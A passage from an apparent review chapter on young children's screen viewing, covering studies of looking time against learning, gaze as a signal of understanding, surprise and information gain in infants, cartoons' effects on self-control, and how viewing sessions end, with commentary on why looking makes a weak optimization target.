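Shepherd and Kidd (2024), in *Visual engagement is not synonymous with learning in young children*, directly tested whether salience that increases looking also increases learning. They recruited 55 children aged three to six, 25 at a science museum and 30 in their laboratory at Berkeley, and taught them made-up names for six small toy monsters. Each monster appeared on the screen twice while a voice asked "Do you see the X?" and added "What a nice X!", where X was the monster's name.

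The experimenters randomly assigned each child to one of two versions. In the plain version, the monsters appeared on a still gray background. In the moving version, they appeared in front of colorful, silent videos of natural-looking scenes, with a different video every time. The soundtrack was the same in both. Parents wore blindfolds or closed their eyes, and listened to music through headphones, so they couldn't help their children.

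The child then took two tests. In the first, which the paper calls implicit, two monsters appeared side by side and the voice asked her to find one. She got it right if she looked longer at the correct monster during a two-second window just after hearing its name. In the second, the explicit test, an experimenter put all six real toys on the table and asked for each by name, putting the toys back and shuffling them each time. A child who guessed would therefore be right about one time in six.

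The eye tracker produced complete data for 49 of the children, 26 with the plain background and 23 with the moving one. The average age in both groups was about five.

| Measure | Plain background | Moving background | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the screen during the lesson | 81.04% | 87.41% | |
| Correct toy handed over | 53% | 47% | About 17% |
| Correct monster looked at longer | 72.39% | 71.64% | 50% |

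The moving backgrounds raised looking by about six percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but they didn't raise learning on either test. On the explicit test, children in the moving group got about a third of a toy fewer right on average than those in the plain group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

Because this result comes from a randomized experiment, the extra looking can be attributed to the backgrounds. But with 49 children and six toys, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect on learning. If individual scores on the explicit test had a standard deviation of 30 points (a guess, for illustration), the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 points in favor of the moving backgrounds to about 23 points in favor of the plain ones.

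### Children who hardly looked away

Within the plain group, children who looked more during the lesson handed over more of the right toys, but within the moving group, children who looked more handed over fewer. The difference between these two patterns was significant after allowing for age (p = 0.0017).

Shepherd and Kidd suggest that the children who barely looked away were overstimulated. They also write that raising attention with salient features "resulted in worse learning outcomes," which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. They randomly assigned each child a background but did not assign how much each child looked, and children who stare may differ in other ways from children who glance around. The randomized comparison between backgrounds found no significant loss of learning.

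The reversal could occur without overstimulation if the background changes which children look most. Children have little reason to keep looking at a gray screen except interest in the monster, so those who look most in the plain group are probably the most interested. A moving background gives children another reason to look, so those who look most may be the ones who find it hardest to ignore a moving scene. Those children might have struggled with the names anyway.

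There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the reversal. It didn't appear on the implicit test, perhaps because choosing between two monsters was easy enough for most children. With 23 children in the moving group, a few unusual ones could change the slope of the line. And if the videos had simply drawn children's eyes away from the monsters, those who looked at the monsters more should have learned more names, but Shepherd and Kidd found no sign of this in either group.

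Even so, this possibility is a reason to worry about using looking as a proxy for learning. A company might test its plain videos, find that children who look more learn more, and conclude, correctly for those videos, that looking is a fair measure of learning. If its system then increased looking by adding movement behind the lesson, that change could eliminate or even reverse the relationship the company was relying on.

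### A faster cartoon at home

Rose, Lamont and Reyland (2021), in *Watching television in a home environment*, used real entertainment rather than toy monsters on a gray screen. They visited 41 children aged three and four at home twice each, and showed an episode of a popular animated program each time. One episode was faster paced than the other, so each child could be compared with herself.

The children paid much more attention to the faster episode. *Passive and active screen time relate differently to attention in preschool children* (Nustad and Abrahamsson, 2026) reports an η² of 0.48 for this difference, which means that the switch between episodes accounted for nearly half of the variation in looking that the test compared. The children's understanding of the two episodes did not differ significantly.

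Comprehension was high for both episodes, so this result is weaker than it first appears. If most children can answer most of the questions after either episode, there is little room for a difference in scores. The episodes also differ in more than pace, and the faster one may, for example, have had better jokes.

Rose and colleagues see their results as some evidence against the idea that fast entertainment harms young children. This is fair for comprehension, but what such programs do to children's self-control afterward is a separate question. Nustad and Abrahamsson suggest that children may adapt how they attend to suit the program. A child watching a slow story can glance away without missing much. If so, some of the looking that a slow episode loses wasn't needed to follow the story.

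Changing the room, like changing the program, can increase looking without improving comprehension. In *The relationship of visual attention to children's comprehension of television*, five-year-olds without toys looked at *Sesame Street* nearly twice as much as those with toys but understood it no better.

None of these experiments shows that the extra looking did any harm, so they don't support the claim that fast cartoons stop preschoolers from following a story. But anyone choosing what a system should optimize needs to know whether increasing looking also increases understanding. Moving backgrounds and a faster cartoon each increased looking without a detectable gain in understanding.

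### Sounds and flashes that point at something

Formal features can also help a child learn. Calvert and Gersh reported in 1987 that sound effects at important points in a televised story helped kindergartners understand it. A sound placed this way can draw back a child's wandering attention in time for the part she needs to understand the story.

Experiments on imitation suggest that the kind of sound matters even for infants. Researchers tested whether infants would copy simple actions a day after seeing them. Infants who had watched a live demonstration did better than infants who had never seen the actions, but infants who had watched a video with music did not. In a second experiment, the researchers added sound effects that matched the actions, and infants did copy from the video. The researchers think that music gives infants more to process and draws their attention away from the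 actions. A matching sound presumably draws attention to the action, since it occurs at the same time and fits it.

A baby may look where a flash directs her without learning anything from it. In an experiment by Wu and Kirkham, a flashing red square marked the place on a screen where an object would appear with its own sound. Babies given only this cue didn't learn which sound went with which place. A later experiment, *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy*, began by pairing the square with an ostensive signal, a sign that someone is addressing the baby, such as eye contact or a greeting. After that, babies did learn from the flashing square. When they heard a sound and saw only blank frames, they looked at the frame where that sound's object had appeared.

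The babies in the later experiment may have come to treat the flash as a kind of pointing, or they may just have needed more time with it, an explanation the paper raises. Either way, the flash's effect on them depended on their earlier experience with it.

### The picture as baby talk

Adults speaking to babies raise their pitch and stretch their vowels, a style called motherese, and babies learn better from it than from ordinary adult speech. Wass and Smith (2014), in *Visual motherese?*, asked whether television for toddlers does something similar with pictures. They took five minutes from each of 14 British programs, seven for toddlers (including *Teletubbies* and *In the Night Garden*) and seven for adults, and analyzed all 105,000 frames by computer.

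Shots in the toddler programs lasted 7.26 seconds on average, or about 8 cuts a minute, compared with 3.3 seconds, or about 18 cuts a minute, in the adult programs. The toddler programs were also brighter and more colorful. Both had about the same amount of flicker, the change in brightness from one frame to the next, which is a rough measure of movement. In the toddler programs, though, the flicker was less spread out and centered nearer the speaking character's face.

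Wass and Smith also measured visual clutter, meaning local variety in color, brightness and edges, which tends to attract the eye. They compared the speaker's face with a random patch of the same frame. A score of 0.5 means clutter doesn't help locate the face, and 1 means it locates the face perfectly. Adult live-action programs scored 0.50 and toddler programs 0.59. So in toddler programs, the features that tend to catch a child's eye were somewhat more likely to be on the speaker's face, where the child needed to look.

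The advantage is small, and some of it may come from animation, since adult cartoons scored 0.55, which wasn't significantly different from the toddler programs. The results suggest that good designers of toddler television have worked out by instinct where to put movement and detail. But the study didn't include viewers, so it can't show whether toddlers understand more as a result.

The slow cutting seems to conflict with the rapid pacing that Goodrich and colleagues found in DVDs for the same age group, but the two studies used different samples and comparisons. Wass and Smith compared the most popular programs on a public channel for young children with drama and comedy for adults, while Goodrich and colleagues compared DVDs for babies with what research suggests babies can follow. People who make videos for toddlers evidently don't all work the same way, and a slow, carefully arranged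 program can be very popular.

### When a feature helps and when it gets in the way

If each duck in the earlier lesson about the five ducks quacks as it swims into view, the quack draws the child's eyes to the duck as the narrator says its number. If the quack comes from a goat crossing the far bank instead, the goat may get just as many looks, but the child will be watching the goat instead of the third duck when the narrator says "three."

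The first quack supports the content because it comes at the right moment and from the right place. The goat competes with the content, as did the videos behind Shepherd and Kidd's monsters, which moved constantly and had nothing to do with the names. Most background music probably falls somewhere in between, though a child has to ignore a drumbeat under the narrator's voice to follow the words.

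The same feature can also help one child and confuse another. A cut from the ducks to a close-up of the number five may help a five-year-old, who knows that the number refers to the ducks, but an 18-month-old may think the ducks have gone and something else has started. A producer can't classify cuts as good or bad without knowing who is watching.

The duck and the goat both raise total looking time, so that measure can't distinguish them. An eye tracker could, but looking at the right thing doesn't guarantee learning, since the children who looked most at the monsters didn't learn more of their names.

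A producer can test what the quacks in a counting video do by making a second version with the same quacks at the same volume, each delayed by three seconds. If children look equally at both versions but count better after the original, the timing helped them learn. If they count equally well after both, the quacks were only holding their attention.

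## When looking is a sign of understanding

Preschoolers look less at programs they can't follow, so a child's gaze carries some information about what she understands. This is the best argument for letting a system use gaze as a signal, although a producer can also increase looking without increasing understanding.

### Five-year-olds with and without toys

The experiment in which toys reduced looking but not comprehension also supports this argument. In *The relationship of visual attention to children's comprehension of television*, Lorch, Anderson and Levin (1979) showed 72 five-year-olds a 40-minute version of *Sesame Street*, half in a room with toys and half in a room without. The two groups understood the program equally well, but within each group the children who looked more also understood more.

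These two results seem to contradict each other, but four imaginary children can produce both.

| Child | Room | Time looking | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No toys | 85% | 8 of 10 |
| Ben | No toys | 75% | 6 of 10 |
| Cara | Toys | 45% | 8 of 10 |
| Dev | Toys | 35% | 6 of 10 |

In each room, the child who looks ten points more gets two more questions right. Between the rooms, looking differs by 40 points but understanding is the same. A system that pooled the data from all four children would rank Ben above Cara, though she understood more. A company that collects looking times from both car seats and playrooms would make this mistake all the time.

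Lorch and her coauthors concluded that in a normal viewing setting, how much children look at a program may depend on how well they can understand it from moment to moment. On this account, a child with toys looks up when the program makes sense to her and goes back to her blocks when it doesn't, so she mostly gives up looks she didn't need.

The link between looking and understanding held even for questions about material that the program presented only in sound. Children could hear that material without facing the screen, so they can't have learned the answers by looking. More likely, the children who looked more were also listening more, or were following the story well enough to want to do both.

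The researchers decided which children got toys, but they didn't control how much each child within a room looked. A child who knows a lot of words, or who watches *Sesame Street* every morning, might look more and answer better without either one causing the other. Testing whether understanding causes looking requires making the program harder to understand and seeing whether children look less.

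### Making a program harder to follow

In *The effects of TV program comprehensibility on preschool children's visual attention*, Anderson, Lorch and colleagues (1981) made segments of a program hard to understand and found that preschoolers looked at them less. Together with the toys experiment, this finding became a main support for the view that young children's attention depends on whether they can follow what is on.

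Very young children don't show this effect. Kirkorian and Anderson, in *Effect of sequential video shot comprehensibility on attentional synchrony*, summarize experiments that compared shots in a meaningful order with the same shots shuffled. Toddlers begin to look more at the meaningful order at about 18 months, and the preference is well established by 24 months. Both versions contain the same faces, colors and noises, so formal features can't easily explain the difference. The age pattern also means that a video for one-year-olds can stop making sense and still hold their attention.

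If many preschoolers look away at the same point in a program, the scene may well have stopped making sense to them. Steady looking is harder to interpret because either a good story or a moving background can produce it.

### Where four-year-olds look when the story is scrambled

An eye tracker also records where on the screen a child is looking. Adults watching a film tend to look at the same spot at the same moment, which researchers call attentional synchrony. This comes partly from salience, since movement draws everyone's eyes, and partly from following the story. In one earlier experiment that Kirkorian and Anderson describe, an animated character left the picture at one edge and reappeared at the opposite edge in the next shot. Adults looked to the opposite edge before the character reappeared, while four-year-olds tended to look there only afterward.

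Kirkorian and Anderson tested how much of this agreement depends on the story. They showed 30 four-year-olds and 32 adults ten segments of *Sesame Street*, about 19 minutes in total. Half of each age group saw the shots in their original order, and half saw them shuffled within each segment, along with their sound. For each of 561 frames, they drew an ellipse around the points where the viewers in a group were looking, so a small ellipse means that the viewers agreed.

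With the shots in their original order, the children's ellipse at the start of a shot was about twice the size of the adults'. Shuffling the shots enlarged the adults' ellipse by about a quarter but barely changed the children's.

The adults' ellipse also shrank as a segment went on, presumably because they were building a shared idea of what would happen next. At the estimated rates, it would shrink by about a quarter over a segment of average length (19 shots), and the children's by only about 6 percent. When the shots were out of order, neither group's ellipse changed reliably from one shot to the next.

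Shuffling a story makes two-year-olds look less, but it barely changes where four-year-olds look. Jing et al. (2023) found much the same with 20 four-year-olds and 20 adults who watched a single *Sesame Street* segment. The story's coherence affected the children's gaze only in the short time around cuts.

Kirkorian and Anderson suggest, as one explanation, that some four-year-olds are starting to anticipate the next shot while others just return their eyes to the middle of the screen, so the group's gaze is scattered even when the story is clear. They didn't test comprehension, so their experiment can't show whether the children who anticipated were the ones who followed the story. It does give designers a reason not to test a gaze measure on colleagues, because agreement in gaze might seem to measure comprehension well in adults but indicate very little about four-year-olds.

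The recordings were also much poorer for the children. Even with a laboratory tracker and a camera that followed the viewer's head, fewer than half of the possible readings from the children were usable, compared with more than 80 percent from the adults. A reading counted only if the viewer's gaze landed on the screen, so some of the children's readings were unusable because they were looking elsewhere.

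### The same look from different children

Gaze can be more informative when the researcher knows in advance which part of the screen contains what the child is meant to learn. In *Attention to text in video predicts young children's orthographic knowledge*, Kaefer and Neuman (2025) showed 66 American four-year-olds three 90-second videos. Each video used rap to teach one difficult word, such as "hypothesis," and flashed the written word on the screen with movement and sound effects. The children looked at the written word only about 7 percent of the time it was on screen. They looked far longer at pictures and characters that showed what it meant.

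Afterward, the children tried to pick out each written word from a set of four. They were right 33 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Time spent looking at the words accounted for about 41 percent of the differences in scores among children who knew many letters, but made no difference among those who knew few.

This makes sense, because a child who doesn't know her letters sees "hypothesis" as a row of squiggles. A camera would record the same look from her as from a classmate who can name the *h* and the *y*, so a system would need to know something about each child to interpret the look. The result is somewhat tentative because it comes from splitting a small group in two. When Kaefer and Neuman repeated the study with 59 slightly younger children and different words, the children did no better overall than chance. Those who looked at the words more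 still recognized more of them, but letter knowledge mattered less.

Where babies look also matters. Taylor and Herbert (2013), in *Infant and adult visual attention during an imitation demonstration*, showed babies of 6, 9 and 12 months a video of a person demonstrating actions with a puppet. Babies who later copied the actions had looked more at the person and less at the background than babies who didn't. Adults watching the same video looked mainly at the puppet, so an engineer who scored attention by its similarity to adult gaze would have given the successful babies lower scores.

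Pointing can predict differences in learning that even perfect gaze data would miss. In *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014) showed 16-month-olds pairs of unfamiliar objects and waited for the child to point to one. For some pairs they then demonstrated what the chosen object did, and for others what the ignored one did. The children watched both kinds of demonstration equally attentively, but ten minutes later they copied the actions significantly more for the objects they had chosen.

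Children can look less even when the teaching is good. Vlach, Kaul and colleagues (2022), who studied how children learn categories in science, recommend spaced practice, which puts gaps between examples. They advise teachers not to be discouraged if students look less or forget things during it. A system that rewarded looking would tend to shorten those gaps.

### Too predictable or too surprising

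Babies can't answer questions about a story, so researchers who want to know why babies look away have used events simple enough to describe with numbers. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 babies aged seven and eight months a series of cartoon boxes. Each box opened every two seconds and either contained a toy or was empty. The toy was always there the first time. After that, it appeared with a fixed probability, which varied between boxes from 0 to 100%. Each box kept opening and closing until the baby looked away for one second.

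The researchers measured how surprising each opening was by comparing it with the expectations of an ideal learner, a simple mathematical model that counts what has happened so far. The model starts by treating "toy" and "empty" as equally likely, as if it had already seen each of them once. The probability it gives to an event is therefore

*p* = (times the event has happened + 1) ÷ (openings so far + 2)

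and the surprise, measured in bits, is −log₂ *p*. An event that the model considers certain has a surprise of 0 bits, a coin toss has 1 bit, and rarer events have more.

| What the baby has seen | What happens next | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy four times | Toy | 5/6 | 0.26 bits |
| Toy three times, empty twice | Empty | 3/7 | 1.22 bits |
| Toy four times | Empty | 1/6 | 2.58 bits |

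The babies were most likely to look away from events like those in the first and last rows. They were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits, close to the middle row. Kidd and colleagues suggest that babies avoid wasting effort on things they already know or can't yet learn. A second experiment, with three boxes and 30 babies, gave the same U-shaped curve. *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* later reported the same curve for sounds.

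In *Visual Attention Preference for Intermediate Predictability in Young Children*, Cubit, Canale and colleagues ran a four-window version of the experiment with 72 children aged three to six. These children also tended to keep watching when events were moderately surprising, and the curve was about the same for younger and older children.

But the effect is small. In the experiment with one box, an event whose surprise was two standard deviations from the average was about 23 percent more likely to end a look than an event of average surprise. Nothing suggests that 1.25 bits is also the right amount of surprise for a cartoon, where a baby sees faces and animals and hears voices instead of watching one toy in one box.

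The curve also makes look-aways harder to interpret. A baby may look away because she has worked out what the box does or because she can't make sense of it, and the camera records the same head turn either way. A producer who sees babies look away at the third repetition of a song can't tell from the looking data whether to make the song harder or easier. Neither Kidd's team nor Cubit's tested whether children learn more from events at the level of surprise they prefer.

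### Looking as a search for something to learn

Surprise is an imperfect guide for a learner. Each raindrop is surprising because it lands in an unpredictable place, but a baby could watch the rain all afternoon without getting better at guessing where the next drop will fall. A sensible learner would attend to whatever is currently improving her predictions. Researchers call this improvement learning progress, or information gain.

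*Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (Poli, Serino and colleagues, 2020) tested whether babies do this. A later paper from the same group, *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025), explains the method. Eight-month-olds saw a shape in the middle of a screen, then again in one of the four quarters. In some sequences it always went to the same quarter, and in others it went there 80 or 60 percent of the time. Each sequence ended when the baby looked away for a second.

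The researchers calculated how much each appearance changed an ideal learner's expectations. Before the first one, the learner gives each quarter a 25 percent chance. Once the shape has appeared at the top left, the learner might raise that quarter to 40 percent and lower the others to 20 percent each. The information gain adds up, over the four quarters,

new probability × log₂(new probability ÷ old probability)

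which here comes to 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) + 3 × 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.08 bits. If the shape then keeps going to the top left, the eleventh appearance there raises the learner's expectation only from 79 to 80 percent, a gain of about 0.001 bits.

Now suppose the shape has landed in each quarter ten times, in no particular order. Wherever it goes next, the surprise is 2 bits, because the learner still gives each quarter a one-in-four chance. But the gain is again only about 0.001 bits, because one more appearance hardly changes those chances.

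Information gain turned out to be the strongest predictor of the babies' looking. They looked longer when a shape's appearance had more to teach them and tended to leave when it no longer did, while surprise and predictability mattered less. Rietvelt (2020), in *Individual differences in infants' cognitive abilities underlying learning*, a bachelor's thesis, reanalyzed these data together with those of additional babies, 70 in all. It again found strong evidence for learning progress, and moderate evidence against a straight-line effect of surprise. (A test for a straight line could easily miss a U-shaped curve, so this doesn't refute the experiments with the boxes.)

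de Boer and colleagues gave 60 of the babies an intelligence test at three and a half. Those whose looking had followed information gain more closely as babies tended to score higher. The families were mostly white and well educated, and the researchers departed from their registered plan in three ways, including the measure of looking they used. Even if the link is real, it is a link between a baby's habits and her later score. It doesn't mean that showing babies more informative videos would make them cleverer.

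If this account is right, a baby's long look is partly a sign that she is learning, which supports using gaze as a signal. But the babies in these experiments were learning where a trefoil would appear, and the calculation counts that the same as learning something useful. The process also starts again with each new shape, and the largest gains come near the beginning. A feed that showed a strange new animal every 30 seconds could keep producing those early gains without ever letting a child get further with one idea. This is only a guess, because none of these studies tested a feed.

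### Predicting what a child learned from her gaze

Coronel, Sweitzer and colleagues (2026) come closest to a system that infers understanding from gaze. In *Fusing theory-guided machine learning and bio-sensing*, they tracked the eye movements of 197 children watching an educational video. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Can Spot the Exact Moments Kids Start to Learn*, the children were aged four to eight, and the video was a four-minute lesson on how animals use camouflage, put together from two YouTube series. The children answered questions before the video, to measure what they already knew, and took a test afterward.

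The researchers then trained two neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to predict each child's learning from her eye movements. One was based on a theory that what a child has already taken in affects what she looks at next and how she understands it. For example, a glance at a moth on a tree trunk may mean more if the child took in the explanation of camouflage a minute earlier. The network based on this theory predicted learning more accurately than the other for children whose data it hadn't trained on. ScienceBlog reports that the method can also identify the moments in a video when children are learning key concepts.

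This is better evidence for gaze than total viewing time would be, because the researchers checked it against a test of what the children had learned. But beating another network is a modest standard, and a more useful test is how much the tool improves on simpler predictions. If 65 of every 100 children pass, a program that always predicts a pass will be right 65 percent of the time. A program that uses each child's age and earlier answers will probably do better, since an eight-year-old has a large advantage over a four-year-old. If eye movements mostly reveal a child's age, the program could use the age directly, without eye tracking.

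It is also uncertain how far the result extends to other lessons or to young children in particular. All the children watched the same four-minute video about camouflage, and half of the age range is older than the children considered here. A network trained on that video has learned when looking is a sign of understanding in that lesson, and those moments would be different in a lesson on counting.

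ScienceBlog reports the hope that videos will eventually adapt to a learner in real time. This study used no adaptive videos and did not test whether steering a child's eyes toward the gaze pattern of successful learners would help her learn. There is reason to doubt that it always would, because that pattern may be a result of understanding. A child who understands camouflage, for example, may search the bark for the moth because she knows that something could be hiding there.

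An editor could add a flashing arrow so that every child looked at the moth. The arrow might help, just as well-timed sound effects helped kindergartners follow a story. It might also make a child look at the moth without giving her the idea that led other children to look there, and Shepherd and Kidd have shown that children can look more without learning more. Either way, looking at the moth would no longer show which children understood, which is one way a good predictor can fail as a target.

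## What children are like after viewing, and whether they can stop

All the signals described so far come from a child who is still watching. Her parents also have to deal with what happens when viewing ends and she has to hand back the tablet, put on her shoes or wait for lunch. Researchers have studied two problems at this stage that watch time doesn't measure: weaker self-control after some programs, and trouble stopping.

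### Nine minutes of *SpongeBob*

In 2011 the psychologists Angeline Lillard and Jennifer Peterson published the best-known experiment on self-control after viewing. In it, 60 four-year-olds spent nine minutes watching the fast cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, watching the slow cartoon *Caillou*, or drawing. *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention* (Namazi and Sadeghi, 2024) describes the experiment along with 14 other papers.

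The children then took tests of executive function, the skills used to control attention and behavior in pursuit of a goal. They moved discs between pegs according to rules, repeated numbers backward, and touched a different part of the body from the one the experimenter named. They also had to wait if they wanted a larger treat instead of a small one right away. The *SpongeBob* group did significantly worse than the other two groups on both the waiting task and the other tests.

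Lillard and Peterson relied only on parents' questionnaires for what the children were like before viewing. The two cartoons also differ in much more than speed. SpongeBob's body stretches, melts and re-forms, while Caillou mostly does things a real four-year-old might do.

### Fast pacing or impossible events

The result has two main explanations. One is overstimulation, in which rapid changes on the screen use up a child's capacity to concentrate. The other is that children may have to work hard to make sense of fantastical events, which can't happen in reality, and so have less capacity left for whatever comes next. For example, even babies expect solid objects to stay solid, so a body passing through a wall conflicts with what a child expects.

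Lillard's team published three more experiments in 2015. In one, 160 children aged four and six scored lower on the puzzles and games after watching either of two fast, fantastical cartoons for 11 minutes than after free play. In another, 60 four-year-olds either watched *SpongeBob*, watched an educational cartoon about a talking dog (*Martha Speaks*), or read a *Martha Speaks* book. Those who watched the educational cartoon did about as badly as those who watched *SpongeBob*, and worse than those who read the book.

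The third experiment tried to separate the effects of pace and fantasy. It used 80 four-year-olds and four cartoons, one for each combination of fast or slow and fantastical or realistic. Scores were lower after the fantastical cartoons, and pacing made no difference.

*The Short-Term Impact of Animation on the Executive Function of Children* (Fan, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) used the same design with 218 Chinese children aged four to seven. In one test, children had to say "night" when shown a picture of the sun and "day" when shown the moon. They averaged 12.2 out of 16 after 11 minutes of a highly fantastical cartoon and 14.3 after a more realistic one. Scores on tests of memory and flexibility were lower too, and again pacing had no effect.

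The difference on the sun-and-moon test is more than one standard deviation, nearly as large as the 2.5-point gap between the four-year-olds and the seven-year-olds in the same study. If 11 minutes of an ordinary cartoon usually set a child's self-control back by almost three years, teachers would have noticed. The study used only one cartoon for each combination of pacing and fantasy, so other features of those cartoons, such as their violence or jokes, could have contributed to the difference.

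Studies also define pace differently. Fan and colleagues classed *Tom and Jerry* as slow because they counted only complete changes of setting, such as from a swimming pool to a playground. Another team classed it as fast and found that 279 children were slower at puzzles and sorting beads after watching it than after watching *Barney*. The impossible events could explain both results.

### Changing only the editing

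Showing children the same material in a fast edit and a slow edit tests pacing more cleanly. Namazi and Sadeghi include four experiments that did this. One, run by Anderson's team in the 1970s, used *Sesame Street*, and the other three used a narrator reading a picture book.

| Children | Video | After the fast edit |
|---|---|---|
| 72 aged four | *Sesame Street*, 40 minutes | No clear difference in puzzles or play |
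| 37 aged four to seven | One book, 3.5 minutes | Fewer errors on an attention test; six-year-olds shifted attention better, four-year-olds worse |
| 70 aged two to four and a half | The same book, 4 minutes | More switching from toy to toy |
| 187 aged three and a half to five | Two books, 5 to 6 minutes | No difference in self-control; quicker responses, but only after the realistic story |

These results don't agree well enough to support a rule about cuts. Switching toys might mean that a child can't settle, or just that she feels lively. The *Sesame Street* of the 1970s was also slower than today's programs, and the other videos lasted only a few minutes, so we can't learn much from these experiments about half an hour of clips with a cut every second.

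The last experiment in the table is also evidence against the fantasy explanation, because children showed better self-control after the fantastical story than after the realistic one.

### Toddlers and *Looney Tunes*

Fantastical scenes often contain more movement and flicker than realistic ones, so children might be reacting to those features rather than to the impossible events. Essex, Bedford and colleagues (2025), in *Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons*, tried to rule this out with 36 toddlers aged 18 months. They paired clips that came from the same *Looney Tunes* episodes and had the same characters, but only one clip in each pair showed an impossible event. In one of the impossible clips, Daffy Duck multiplies to perform a dance routine. Each toddler saw the two sets of clips on separate visits about a week apart.

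The test relied on eye movements because 18-month-olds can't follow instructions. A black dot flashed on one side of the screen, and a second later a red circle appeared on the other side and turned into a cartoon animal when the toddler looked at it. A toddler who learned the pattern could ignore the dot and look straight to where the animal would appear. The toddlers took the test once before the cartoons and again after each of three showings, which totaled about seven minutes.

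By the last round, the share of these well-controlled looks had risen by 45 percentage points with the realistic clips and by 28 points with the fantastical ones. The estimated effect was small, at a fifth of a standard deviation, and only about 25 toddlers had enough usable data in the last round.

Essex and colleagues found no sign that the impossible events had captured the toddlers' attention, since fixations (the moments when the eyes rest on one spot) lasted about equally long for both sets of clips. If this is right, a measure of attention capture during the video would miss the negative effect afterward. But the clips weren't perfectly matched, as the fantastical ones had about 24 percent more flicker and 19 cuts instead of 14. With only eight pairs of clips, differences of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

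### What the combined evidence says

Dolan (2025), in *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children's cognitive resources*, reports on the two newest meta-analyses of these experiments, by Ashley Hinten, Damian Scarf and Kana Imuta. Across 19 studies with 1,431 children, pacing had no significant overall effect on performance after viewing. Across 16 studies with 1,297 children, fantastical programs moderately lowered performance. Hinten calls the difference "not especially large" and stresses how much the studies varied, with some finding better performance after fantasy.

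Pacing may still do some harm. Hinten's team found that it had more negative effects on attention and inhibition (the ability to hold back an automatic response) than on planning and problem-solving. An average effect near zero could therefore hide a small harm to the skills a child needs when someone tells her to wait.

The fantasy explanation is also uncertain. One team showed 143 five-year-olds cartoons with low, medium or high levels of fantasy, and the medium group did worst. If impossible events exhaust children, the high group should have done worst. Another team had children either watch or play through the same fantastical events in a game about a panda in space. Only watching lowered their inhibitory control, so the drop may depend on having nothing to do.

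This matters for generated video because generators easily produce impossible events, such as the horse that hatches from an egg, sometimes by accident. None of these experiments tested AI-generated clips. A rule against impossible events would also eliminate a large part of children's fiction, including some they learn from. A limit on cuts per minute would be easier to enforce, but the evidence for it is weaker.

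A company could instead test some children with a game like the sun-and-moon one just after they watch a new series, and others just after a familiar, gentle series. It couldn't do this every evening with the same child because, as Fan and colleagues point out, such tasks stop working as tests once they lose their novelty.

### Why none of this establishes lasting harm

The experiments in the 2024 review tested children immediately after viewing and did not follow them through the day to see when their scores recovered. Hinten's view that the effect is "short-lasting" is therefore more an expectation than a measurement. A drop in self-control just after a cartoon does not establish lasting harm. Some researchers suspect that many small drops add up over the years, but an 11-minute experiment can't show this.

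People who believe viewing does lasting harm usually rely on cohort studies, which record how much children watch and how they develop, and often find a link between the two. *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children*, a 2026 review of research on ages two to five, reports that more screen exposure commonly goes with poorer attention and executive function. *Performance on an attention test is positively related to reading* used a computer test instead of parents' opinions, with 1,057 children in Leipzig. Among those aged three to six and a half, heavier viewers of films and television more often responded when they should have held back.

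But the link could run the other way. Suppose that restless children make 12 errors on such a test and calm children make 8, however much they watch. The parents of the restless children need a break, so they let their children watch for two hours a day, while the parents of the calm children allow one. A researcher would find that each extra hour goes with four more errors, even though turning off every television in the study would not reduce the number of errors.

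Studies that adjust for age, sex and family income may still be comparing children who differ in other ways. Following children over time shows whether viewing or trouble concentrating was recorded first, but a child's temperament may precede both. *Longitudinal Links Between Media Use and Focused Attention Through Toddlerhood* followed toddlers in this way and states that it can't infer cause. It relied on mothers' reports for both viewing and attention, and didn't record what the children watched. Vedechkina and Borgonovi describe much of the television research as correlational, with small effects.

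A trial that randomly assigned children to years of television would give stronger evidence, but few parents would agree to it. The closest studies are short. Nustad and Abrahamsson describe a six-week comparison in which preschoolers who watched recorded stories did worse on attention tests than those who had an adult read and talk with them. This is a good reason to read to children, but it doesn't show whether the recordings did any harm, because time with an adult may have improved the other group's scores.

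### How viewing usually ends

Whether a child can stop is easier to study, because every session ends. The University of Washington's *Two-minute warnings make kids' screen time tantrums worse* (2016) describes a study led by Alexis Hiniker, in which 28 families with children aged one to five kept screen-time diaries for two weeks. Most endings went well. Parents recorded a neutral reaction to 59 percent of them, a positive one to 19 percent and a negative one to 22 percent.

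Sessions most often ended because something else had to happen, such as leaving for school (39 percent). In another 25 percent, the child lost interest, which parents had thought was rare. Only 11 percent ended at a natural stopping point, such as the end of a video or game. Stopping was easier at these points and when it was part of a routine.

A two-minute warning from a parent made children more upset. This pattern held up in every check the researchers ran to see whether parents gave warnings mainly when they expected trouble. Children were calmer when they could blame the technology. One couple's son had repeated tantrums over a show he had watched on vacation, until they told him it wasn't available in Seattle.

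*Tantrums, toddlers and technology* studied 269 children aged two and three with questionnaires and observation. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Meltdowns and Media*, the researchers showed the toddlers an episode of *Daniel Tiger* about coping with being upset, stopped it in the middle without warning, and watched how they reacted. Tantrums were most likely among toddlers whose parents used media to calm them down, even after the researchers accounted for temperament.

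The institute's article treats this as an early sign of a media problem. That may be so, but parents whose children have the most tantrums also have the most reason to give them a tablet. A tantrum when someone cuts off *Daniel Tiger* is also weak evidence against the show, since experts recommend it and many adults would complain about being interrupted too.

### What autoplay changed

Hiniker, Heung and colleagues next ran an experiment, *Coco's Videos*, comparing ways to end a viewing session. They gave 24 families with children aged three to five a tablet with an app for planning what to watch. The child, often with a parent, set a time limit, picked something to do afterward, and chose videos that fit the time. When the session ended, a cartoon character called Coco said, for example, "Now it's time to read. Are you ready to read?"

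Each family used three versions of the app, for one week per version, in varying order. In the neutral version, the child could press a button to start again. The lock-out version had no button and locked the child out for three minutes. The autoplay version had the button but also began playing recommended videos in a small window in the corner.

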